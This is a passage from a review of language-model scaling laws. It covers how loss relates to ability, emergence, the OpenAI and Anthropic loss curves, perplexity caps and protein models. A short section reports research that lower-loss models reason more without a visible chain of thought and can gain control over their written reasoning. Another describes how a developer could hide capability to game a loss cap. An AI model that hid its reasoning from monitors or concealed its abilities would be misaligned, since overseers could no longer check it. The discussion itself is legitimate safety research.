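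Under the skills account, loss will keep falling as a power law only if the frequencies of skills that no model has yet learned follow the same power law as those of common skills. Sharma and Kaplan describe a manifold shaped like a pancake, whose thickness matters only to very large models. Once a model could resolve that thickness, the manifold's dimension would rise and loss would fall more slowly. In the Wikipedia articles, correlations between tokens weaken at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at a different rate beyond it. The experiments stayed within the first range, so according to the theory's formula, enough extra data could change the exponent.

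The superposition theory has a similar limit. Liu and colleagues note that model families with up to about 70 billion parameters grew mainly in width, but larger ones seem to have grown mainly in depth. They expected the loss from limited depth to matter more in these larger models, but their 2025 theory had no formula for it.

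## Whether lower loss means a more capable model

Scaling laws predict a larger model's loss, which measures how well it guesses the next token, but the people paying for the model want to know whether it will write working code or answer a medical question correctly. Scaling laws can help them only if loss also predicts ability. There is strong evidence that scale predicts loss, but loss is a less reliable guide to ability. It predicts average scores across many tests well, and it is useful for comparing models trained on the same text. It is much less reliable for a single test, or for comparing models that were trained on different text or trained differently after pre-training.

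### Forecasting test scores from smaller models

In the best-known forecast of this kind, OpenAI used far smaller training runs to predict GPT-4's final loss and its score on a set of programming problems. Both predictions came close. The programming forecast is evidence about ability as well as loss, because the score depends on whether the model's programs pass tests. But it covers one skill in one model, and OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 technical report that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

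In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) count the work on GPT-4 among the early attempts to predict task scores directly from model size, data or compute. They note that scores often followed these quantities only loosely. Many later teams therefore predicted a large model's loss from small runs, then its score from that loss. The two-step predictions are usually more stable, because models with the same loss tend to get the same scores even when they differ in size and amount of training text.

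Gadre and colleagues proposed a law for the step from loss to score in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). The score y depends on the loss L as

$$y = a\,e^{cL} + b$$

where a, b and c come from the fit and c is negative. If c is −1, the exponential is 1 divided by the perplexity, and the score rises in a straight line with it. Suppose two small models have losses of 3.00 and 2.67 nats and score 40% and 44%. The exponential rises from 0.050 to 0.069 between them. For a larger model with a predicted loss of 2.38, it would be 0.093, which gives a forecast of about 49%.

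Gadre and colleagues used such a law to predict accuracy averaged over many tests. Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual tests, but it also hides abrupt changes. If accuracy on each of twenty tests jumps at a different loss, the average climbs in twenty small steps and can look like a smooth curve.

Ruan and colleagues (2024) studied public models to avoid the cost of training new ones. They inferred a few underlying factors from the models' benchmark scores and used these instead of loss to link compute to performance on other tests. Their method can combine models whose losses aren't comparable because the developers used different tokenizers or text. But it predicts scores from other scores, so its success is not direct evidence that loss matters.

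Meta's Llama 3 team predicted a model's score on a task from its loss on that task, instead of its loss on general text. The relationship between that loss and the score also helps explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities. On some tasks, models below a certain size did about as well as guessing, while larger ones did much better. If abilities appear like this, researchers can't predict what a large model will do from the performance of small ones, even if the loss falls smoothly.

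Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time gets the whole answer right 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 90% per token it gets 35% of the answers right, and at 95% it gets 60%. A 15-point rise in accuracy per token therefore raises the test score by 49 points.

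The same calculation works with loss. The probability that a model writes a given answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For an answer of k tokens with an average loss of L nats,

$$P(\text{all correct}) = e^{-kL}$$

Suppose the loss on a ten-token answer starts at 1.6 nats per token and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. This is much faster than loss falls on ordinary text, but a slower fall would only spread the same curve over more compute:

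| Compute | Loss per token | Probability of each token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

On a test of 100 questions, the two smallest models would very probably score zero and the third would answer about two correctly. The ability would seem to appear at around 1,000 times the starting compute, even though the loss had halved at every step.

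If scoring causes the jump, small models should show steady progress when researchers measure the probability of each token or give partial credit. A test with tens of thousands of questions would also reveal progress in the example, where the model with 10 times the starting compute gets about one answer in 3,000 right. A developer could then forecast the score by extending the loss curve and converting the predicted loss into the share of answers that are entirely correct.

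The jump still matters to users. A program with one wrong token usually fails, so a model that gets nine in ten tokens right may be useless to someone who needs the program to run.

The argument also assumes that the probability of each token improves smoothly, but on some tasks it may not. Lourie and colleagues cite research in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent". *Small-Scale Experiments* reviews this research and likewise concludes that carefully chosen metrics remove some but not all of the irregularity. The loss curve can be smooth even when a single ability improves suddenly, as in the skills theory of Michaud and colleagues.

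Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the model picks an option instead of writing a long answer. The score depends on whether the right option is more probable than the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and a tempting wrong one 3%, with the rest spread over irrelevant words. A larger model gives them 20% and 30%. Its loss on the right answer has fallen from 3.9 to 1.6 nats, yet it still chooses the wrong option. A slightly better model might reverse the two probabilities and answer correctly. To forecast the score, a researcher would therefore have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well.

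Neither calculation explains why larger models do steadily worse on some tests. In a multiple-choice test, this could happen if wrong options gained probability faster than right ones, but that doesn't explain why the wrong options would gain faster.

### How often scores follow the loss

Lourie and colleagues went back to the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested and plotted the score on each task separately against loss. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to fit the kind of law that Gadre and colleagues had proposed. The other 28 behaved in five ways:

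- **Inverse:** scores got worse as the loss fell.
- **Nonmonotonic:** scores changed direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- **Noisy:** scores improved overall but varied too much for a useful forecast.
- **Trendless:** scores showed no clear relation to loss.
- **Breakthrough:** scores stayed flat and then rose steeply.

These were not obscure tasks. The collection included established benchmarks such as BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

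Lourie and colleagues then asked whether a task behaves the same way in different experiments. They compared these results with a study by Magnusson and colleagues (2025), which shared ten of the tasks and some of the training collections. To put both studies on one scale, they took 200 saved models from the later study and measured their loss on C4 web pages. These models had 20 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on data from five collections.

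Three of the ten tasks followed clearly different patterns in the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the earlier study but followed a clean scaling law in the later one. The two teams set up the test differently, and Gadre and colleagues offered fewer answer choices. On MMLU, the exam questions used to test Chinchilla, scores rose in both studies, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

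The earlier study found a trend on BoolQ, but the later one didn't. Lourie and colleagues attribute the difference to the later study's models, whose losses were too close together for a trend to show. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore look more regular if researchers tested models with a wider range of losses. The 39% is the share of tasks on which one set of models gave a curve that a developer could extend with confidence, and models may still improve on the other 61%.

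An unusable curve is still a problem for someone planning a large model, whatever the cause. *Small-Scale Experiments* points out that forecasts of ability have the same tuning problems as ordinary scaling sweeps, plus new ones from later stages of training and from the tests themselves. Lourie and colleagues advise researchers to check that a law holds in their own setting before relying on it. They describe these laws as unreliable under current practice, but think better measurement methods might solve some of the problems.

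### Equal loss, different abilities

Two models can have the same average loss and differ greatly at a particular task, because the loss is an average over all the tokens in the test text, and few of them bear on the task. Suppose 1% of the tokens are the results of calculations. Models A and B both have an overall loss of 2.00 nats, but on those tokens A's loss is 0.58 and B's is 0.08. B's loss on the other tokens is then only 0.005 nats higher than A's, which is less than the difference between repeated runs of one model in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues. If a result is ten tokens long, A gets it right 0.3% of the time and B 45%.

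Such a difference usually comes from the training text. Models trained on different collections need to have their loss measured on the same text, and Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of this text could reverse the result. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader public collection, using tasks that included HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description.

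Models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama had equal scores on HellaSwag when they had equal loss on C4. But at equal loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 scored much higher on HellaSwag, and they did so even when their loss on code was higher. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, RedPajama seemed the better training text when models were compared at equal loss on C4, while C4 seemed better when they were compared at equal loss on code.

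One possible reason is that the training data may leave out a kind of text. When Raffel and colleagues built C4, they discarded every page that contained a curly bracket, which removed most computer code. A model trained on C4 therefore predicts code worse than its general ability implies, and its loss on code understates how well it understands everyday English.

Loss predicts ability much better when the training text stays the same. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on the same data to the same loss had matching abilities, even if they differed in size, training settings, network design or tokenizer. A developer can therefore learn a lot from loss alone when comparing two network designs, but needs to test abilities directly when comparing two collections of text, as Patel and Han did when they measured the value of better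 data.

Image models have a similar problem, since the best split of compute for classifying pictures can differ from the best split for generating them.

### What training after pre-training adds

Developers measure pre-training loss on the base model, the version before any later training. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts many problems, a checker grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. OpenAI's o1 and o3 learned this way to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

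Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the losses that OpenAI has published for its models with their scores on an index of ability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
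| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between about 0.902 and 0.904, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gap to reinforcement learning. Lower loss may also raise scores, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. But o3 gained more than twice as much with no real improvement in loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

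These comparisons are uncontrolled. OpenAI may have changed other things between models. o3 also writes much more than GPT-4o before answering, so part of its advantage comes from the compute it uses on each question, which pre-training loss doesn't measure either.

The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI describes as its aggregate measure of language model capability. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability. This puts models evaluated on different tests on one scale. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The reference page *Epoch AI* notes that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

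Faisal reports that Kaplan concluded a model's loss usually indicates the minimum it will be able to do, but not the maximum. That minimum holds only if the developer does the later training competently. Without that training, a base model with a very low loss may respond to an exam question by writing more exam questions, because a page of exam questions would continue that way.

In November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how fast ability rises when loss stays the same. Ivanov used 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The estimate took four steps:

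1. Measure each base model's loss on web pages, code and other text published after all the models' training data, and adjust for the different tokenizers.
2. Look up the finished model's score on the public Epoch index.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from the loss and the release date.
4. Use the date term to estimate how much the score rises in a year for models with equal loss.

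At equal loss, scores improved by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year, so improvement at equal loss was 52% as fast, with a range of 35% to 75%. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

The date term includes everything that improved over those 18 months but doesn't appear in the loss. Better reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, but longer reasoning and training aimed at the benchmarks would have the same effect. Nineteen models are also too few to separate the effects of date and loss precisely, particularly if newer models tend to have lower loss. The estimate changed more when Ivanov used models from only one laboratory, though 52% stayed within the margin of error. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, or to a future in which developers can't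 lower the loss and put all their effort into later training.

Ivanov's result changed little whether loss was measured on web pages, code or other text, but the choice of text reversed some of the comparisons that Lourie and colleagues made. This is probably because the two studies used different kinds of models. Recent open models train on broad mixtures that include plenty of code, so a model that predicts web pages well usually predicts code well too. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on collections with very different amounts of code.

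Later training may still depend on what pre-training provides. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a better predictor. Raschka (2026) similarly writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pre-training gives the model knowledge, later training lets it use that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to a task. Raschka also finds it striking how well loss still tracks perceived performance.

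The scores of GPT-4o and o3 don't show whether base models with lower loss gain more from reinforcement learning, because both models started from base models with similar losses. A better test would be to give the same reinforcement learning to base models with different losses and compare their gains. If the models with lower loss gained more, loss would be a better guide to a model's potential than to its score right after pre-training.

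### Abilities nobody aimed for

Lower loss can also bring abilities that developers didn't set out to create. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that OpenAI base models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without a chain of thought, the written working that a model produces before its answer. Some changes to the network's design also helped.

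Next-token prediction can train a model to calculate, because web pages often state a result without the steps that led to it. To predict the "408" in "17 × 24 = 408", a model has to do the multiplication inside the network. A better predictor gets more of these results right, although its developers trained it only to predict text.

Developers read a model's chain of thought to check what it is doing, so a model that can solve harder problems without writing anything down leaves them less to check. Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. Pre-training loss would therefore give some warning that a model has become better at reasoning without writing, but not that it has gained more control over its written reasoning.

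Even when an ability improves as loss falls, developers may not know in advance how low the loss has to be. After OpenAI published its losses, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). GPT-4's programming score is a partial exception, since OpenAI forecast it from smaller models. But OpenAI had to choose the skill and have a test for it first, so developers can't make such a forecast for an ability that nobody has thought to measure.

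## What the loss records of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models show

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a chart of how their models' pre-training loss had fallen over several years. The charts include some of the most capable systems in existence, which no academic sweep can include. They are much harder to interpret than a sweep because the companies held nothing fixed from one model to the next, so the charts show how fast the loss fell but not why. They are still useful evidence in a dispute from 2024 and 2025 over whether pre-training had stopped producing better models.

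### The claim that pre-training was ending

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and had left earlier that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. At a conference in December, he said the reason was that developers would run out of new text, since computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the general claim of a slowdown by saying that there was no wall.

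OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model so far. It cost developers 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token, yet it did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models on mathematics and science. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had early access, estimated that its pre-training used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. He found it a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. Many commentators took these results as confirmation that larger models were no longer worth their cost.

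### What OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki released the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 base models, beginning with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the loss on its own held-out code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists GPT-4o at about 0.904 nats and GPT-4.5 at about 0.876, so GPT-4o gave the correct next token a typical probability of 40%, and GPT-4.5 gave it 42%.

The gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 was large by the standards of the time, though it looks small. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's data. From 2022 until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year. At that rate, the gain would have taken 15 months, but OpenAI released the two models only nine months apart.

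GPT-4.5's loss was about 3% lower than GPT-4o's. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a reduction of slightly less than 3% from ten times Chinchilla's compute. The match is rough, since the formula describes different text and Karpathy's estimate of a tenfold increase in compute was relative to GPT-4, not GPT-4o. But the scaling law could still hold even though the product was disappointing, because the law predicts only a small reduction in loss from each tenfold increase in compute at this scale.

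Most of OpenAI's other models from this period improved little on loss. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but had barely lower loss, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Raschka takes the same chart as proof that pre-training is not plateauing.

The loss of OpenAI's main models barely changed for years, so the plateau that outsiders saw was real, but they were wrong to take it as a limit. GPT-4.5 reached a lower loss during the same years, and later models went lower still. The chart is less informative about Sutskever's argument from scarce data, because a plot of loss against date doesn't show whether OpenAI found more text, filtered it better, repeated it or had models write it.

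### The break in early 2026

In the METR fit, the loss falls by 0.156 nats a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast as before. At that rate, it falls by 0.117 nats in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

The steep line depends on only a few models, all released within those months, and the analysts placed the bend where it fitted the data best. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit. Some of the fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI's main models to the level its most expensive model had reached the year before, since GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

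One explanation is that OpenAI's progress had been delayed and then came all at once. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements and then used the computing capacity that had built up. Outside estimates put large training runs at three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be long enough for another one. gw thinks other explanations should be judged against this one and criticises METR for leaving it out.

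A 2025 forum comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives some independent support. The commenter expected training compute to keep growing until 2026, when the first data-centre campuses with about a gigawatt of power for a single AI company would be finished.

A rough calculation shows how much extra compute might explain. If pre-training compute grows fourfold a year, as it has across the industry, the law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020 predicts that the loss should fall by about 7% a year, or 0.06 nats from a starting point of 0.90. OpenAI's loss fell by about a third of that each year until 2026, as one would expect if its main models were not growing at the usual pace. Two years of postponed growth would mean 16 times the compute, which by the same law would lower the loss by 13%, from 0.90 to about 0.78 nats. METR's steeper line implies a drop of the same size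 over nine months.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the 2020 law assumes no floor on the loss. The corrected Chinchilla formula includes one, and at Chinchilla's scale it predicts that 16 times the compute would lower the loss by only about 3%, or 0.03 nats, which is a quarter of the drop. Extra compute could therefore explain nearly all of the acceleration or only a small part, depending on how close these models are to the floor, which nobody has measured.

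### Is the bend in the models or in the measurement?

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the chart's shape might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI described the held-out sample as small.

OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may also distort the chart. It is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 2% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by 2% even if the model predicted the code equally well. That is about 0.018 nats, or ten months of progress at the old rate. An uncorrected change could make progress around 2024 look slower than it was, but it can't explain a bend in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

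Ord also objected to the use of code. Recent models are trained with more emphasis on programming, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on other text. If loss on code depended on the amount of code in the training data in the way that Kaplan and colleagues found for web text, doubling the code would lower the loss by 6%, even if the size of the model and the total amount of text stayed the same. That is almost 0.06 nats, about half the drop that the steep line shows over nine months.

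The choice of text made little difference in the open models that Ivanov studied, which makes Ord's explanation less likely. This result doesn't rule out the explanation, because those models came from other developers and the concern is that OpenAI in particular changed its mixture. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same models' losses on a fixed set of ordinary prose.

Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of date. If the models released since February lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, more compute would be enough to explain the acceleration. If they lay below it, OpenAI must have found a way to reach a lower loss with the same compute. Breaking the losses down by the amount and type of training text would help separate the effects of better data from those of better methods.

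### Anthropic's curve and a disclosure about compute

Kaplan responded on 4 December 2026 with Anthropic's loss curve, which covers models from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's ability index.

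The two charts don't show which company has the better base models. Each company tested its models on its own code, as oaoage explains, so only the slopes are comparable, and even those can mislead. Suppose one company's code is twice as hard to predict, with a loss of 1.8 nats against 0.9. If both companies reduce their loss by 10%, the first curve drops by 0.18 nats and the second by 0.09, although the progress is the same. Comparing when the curves bend is safer than comparing how steeply they fall.

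On the same day, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave some of the information missing from the charts. He said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that some used far less. That limit is about 170 times Chinchilla's compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

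McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This is the best available evidence against reading the loss records as simple proof of scaling, because it comes from someone who knows how much compute each model used. But McCandlish was speaking generally about a group of models and did not give the compute used for each point on the curve, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much of the fall in loss came from algorithms. McCandlish may also have counted better training text as an algorithmic gain, and in Patel and Han's small experiments, better text contributed more than better model recipes.

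This is consistent with the scaling laws, which predict how the loss falls for one training recipe as model size, data and compute grow. Developers also improve the recipe, which moves them to a lower curve, so the losses of their successive models reflect both greater scale and better recipes. The combination still lowers the loss of the largest models, but the records don't show that more compute would have done the same with an unchanged recipe.

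### Could loss serve as a speed limit?

Pachocki published the losses to support a proposal that AI companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not train past a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. The proposal would test how reliably loss measures ability, because a company under a limit would have a reason to make its models more capable without lowering their loss.

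The main argument for using loss is that it reflects every kind of improvement in pre-training, which a rule based on compute doesn't. McCandlish warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. Any fixed threshold becomes easier to stay under as companies learn to do more with each operation, whereas a more efficient method that produces a better predictor immediately lowers the loss. Kaplan also calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training.

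Kaplan objects to using loss alone as a limit. It doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, and a cap of 0.89 nats would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that ability began improving faster around the time developers turned to reasoning models, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. That was well before the bend in OpenAI's loss curve. A cap could also lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the less safe way to make a model more capable. If the trend Ivanov found in open models also held for the leading companies, freezing the loss would only halve the speed at which ability improves.

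Kaplan also objects that a company can change the number through its choice of training set-up or test format. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme case. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero in any text that contains a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. A milder version would be harder to notice. If a developer trained a model to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million, its average loss would rise by about 0.13 nats, enough to hide nine months of progress even at the 2026 rate.

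Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggest that auditors could inspect the training program and data, then briefly train the model further to bring out any ability its developer had hidden. But it may be unclear what counts as cheating, because a company might have good reasons to change its tokenizer or to train on something other than next-token prediction, and either change could alter the loss.

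Larsen and colleagues worry more about what companies would do while they waited. Researchers could keep finding better training methods without using them in a large run. If someone stole those methods, or a company broke the agreement, models' abilities could jump almost to the level they would have reached without a limit. Larsen and colleagues therefore want to limit research into pre-training algorithms as well. They also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into an AI researcher better than any human.

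It is difficult to choose a limit in advance because the lowest loss a model can reach is unknown. Starting from 0.78 nats, a loss that kept falling by 0.156 a year would reach zero in five years. That is impossible for real code, so the fall must slow before then. Nobody knows whether models would reach a limit of 0.70 within months or could never reach it. Pachocki acknowledged this problem, the difficulty of comparing companies, and the omission of later training.

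Larsen and colleagues still conclude that the proposal would do more good than harm. They argue that a third party could easily build a shared test set, and that companies could tighten a flawed standard once it existed. Kaplan also supports sharing loss data. But Faisal reports that Kaplan would base limits on a finished model's general ability, its skill at evading safety monitors and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and would have outside auditors inside the companies check the results.

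## The same recipe on proteins, cells, brain recordings, time series and robots

Researchers have also tried large-scale pre-training for proteins, single cells, brain recordings, time-series forecasting and robot control, where data are often much scarcer than text. Protein models get steadily better at predicting structure as they grow, but the largest are worse than medium-sized ones at predicting the effects of mutations. Models of cells and brain activity also improve with scale, but on many practical tests they gain little or do worse than simple methods. For robots, the number of different places and objects in the data matters more than the number of recordings.

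Four questions make these fields comparable:

1. Does the loss on held-out data fall as a power law?
2. Does the improvement reach the task that people want done?
3. Does the model need more data of the same kind, or more varied data?
4. Does the large model beat a simple method?

The last question matters more here than it did for language. Biologists and engineers already have simple statistical methods that work well, so a model can improve with scale and still not be worth using.

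### Proteins: predicting structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Databases store each protein as a string with one letter per amino acid, so researchers can train a transformer on proteins much as they would on text. ESM-2, a family of models from Meta, learned to fill in hidden letters, as BERT does with words. *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic level protein structure with a language model* (Lin, Akin and colleagues, 2022) scaled ESM-2 up to 15 billion parameters and found that the larger models had learned enough to predict the positions of individual atoms.

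A model can learn about a protein's shape by filling in hidden letters because proteins fold, which brings amino acids that are far apart in the string into contact. If a mutation makes one amino acid in a touching pair bulkier, the protein may keep its shape only if the other becomes smaller. The two letters therefore vary together across related proteins, and a model that has learned which positions touch can predict a hidden letter more accurately. To test whether a model has learned this, researchers use contact prediction, a kind of linear probe that identifies the pairs of positions that touch.

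The loss on held-out proteins follows power laws. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, trained more than 300 models with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters. They ran IsoFLOP sweeps at seven budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations, separately for models that predict the next amino acid and models that fill in hidden ones:

| Training task | Growth of best model size | Growth of best amount of data | Fall in loss with 10 times the compute |
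|---|---|---|---|
| Next amino acid | C^0.58 | C^0.42 | 6% |
| Hidden amino acids | C^0.78 | C^0.23 | 8% |

Kaplan and colleagues' law gives a fall of 11% for text. Protein models also have less room to improve. A model that gave all 20 amino acids equal probability would have a loss of 3.00 nats, and the fitted curve for next-amino-acid models has fallen only to 2.24 nats at 10²¹ operations.

The exponent of 0.78 is close to the one that Kaplan and colleagues first found for text, which later work corrected. Some of the mistakes behind that earlier figure don't apply here. Cheng and colleagues ran a full learning-rate schedule for every model. They did leave the embedding table out of their parameter count, but with a vocabulary of about 20 letters, that table is tiny. Ignoring the exponent also makes little difference to performance. When Cheng and colleagues used the same compute to train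 a model with 2.8 billion parameters and one with 10.7 billion, the perplexities on unfamiliar proteins were 10.33 and 10.21, a difference of about 0.01 nats.

### Running out of different proteins

ESM-2 improved only slightly between 3 and 15 billion parameters. Its models were trained on nearly a trillion amino acids, but these came from 45 passes over about 20 billion. To test whether this repetition was the problem, Cheng and colleagues trained models with 150 million and 3 billion parameters on 200 billion amino acids, or 13 passes over a standard database. The larger model overfitted badly when trained to predict masked amino acids, and gained little from its size when trained to predict the next amino acid.

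They then repeated the training on a new dataset of 194 billion amino acids. Most of it came from sources rich in metagenomic data, which researchers obtain by sequencing all the DNA in a sample of soil, seawater or gut contents. Both problems went away. Because the model sizes and training length stayed the same, this is good evidence that the supply of distinct proteins had been the limit.

Near-copies don't add to that supply. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier ESM experiments in which 45 million sequences chosen to differ from one another gave a lower perplexity than a larger database with many similar entries. Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, report that a model with only 35 million parameters came close to the perplexity of the largest ESM-2 after a single pass over its training data. If that holds up on other test proteins, most of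 ESM-2's extra parameters did little to lower its perplexity. They also found that the training loss levelled off, whereas the power laws that Cheng and colleagues fitted keep falling towards zero.

The strongest case for scaling comes from ESM-2's successor, ESM C, and rests on its developers' own figures. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* describes three models that each trained on 6.2 trillion tokens, many of them from metagenomic data:

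| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Performance relative to ESM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 20,700 | 1.3 × 10²² | similar to the 650-million model |
| 600 million | 10,300 | 2.2 × 10²² | rivals the 3-billion model |
| 6 billion | 1,030 | 2.4 × 10²³ | better than every ESM-2 model |

The company first fitted a line to small experiments, in which contact prediction improved linearly with the logarithm of compute. The three large models then performed close to the forecast. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, a summary of the developers' later preprint, reports that the fit has an R² of 0.99 (1 would be perfect) and that ESM-2 levels off over the same range of sizes. The training set had grown from about 50 million sequences to 2.8 billion. More varied data probably explain much of the difference, though the network design had also changed.

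The two protein scaling laws disagree about model size. For the compute used to train the largest ESM C model, extrapolating Cheng and colleagues' law for predicting hidden amino acids gives a model with about 85 billion parameters, trained on 480 billion tokens. EvolutionaryScale used 6 billion parameters and 13 times as many tokens, and it describes only its two smaller models as trained past the optimum. The gap could arise because Cheng and colleagues' law is extrapolated to over 240 times the compute of its largest sweep, or because EvolutionaryScale judged its models by how well they predicted contacts between amino acids rather than by loss.

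The gain also extends to practical work. The research organisation Biohub built ESMFold2, which predicts the structures of proteins and their complexes, on top of a frozen ESM C. Biohub (2026), the organisation's announcement of its own results, reports using the system to design small proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36% to 88% of the compact designs bound to their target, as did 15% to 29% of the designs based on antibodies. These hit rates show that the whole system works, but they don't measure how much the language model's size contributed.

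Scientific American reports Biohub's claim that ESMFold2 surpasses Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3, which searches databases for relatives of a protein and compares them before predicting its structure. On pairs of antibodies and their targets, Neurohive reports a success rate of 50% for ESMFold2 using single sequences and 47% for AlphaFold3 using its search. Each figure has an uncertainty of 2 points, so the two are roughly level, but ESMFold2 did not use a search.

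### Proteins: judging mutations

Doctors often find a mutation in a patient's gene that nobody has studied, and they need to know whether it damages the protein. Laboratories can measure such effects by making thousands of mutants and testing each one. ProteinGym, a public benchmark, collects more than 200 of these experiments. A protein model can make the same judgement without any labelled examples, by comparing two of its own probabilities:

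$$\text{score} = \log p(\text{mutant}) - \log p(\text{natural})$$

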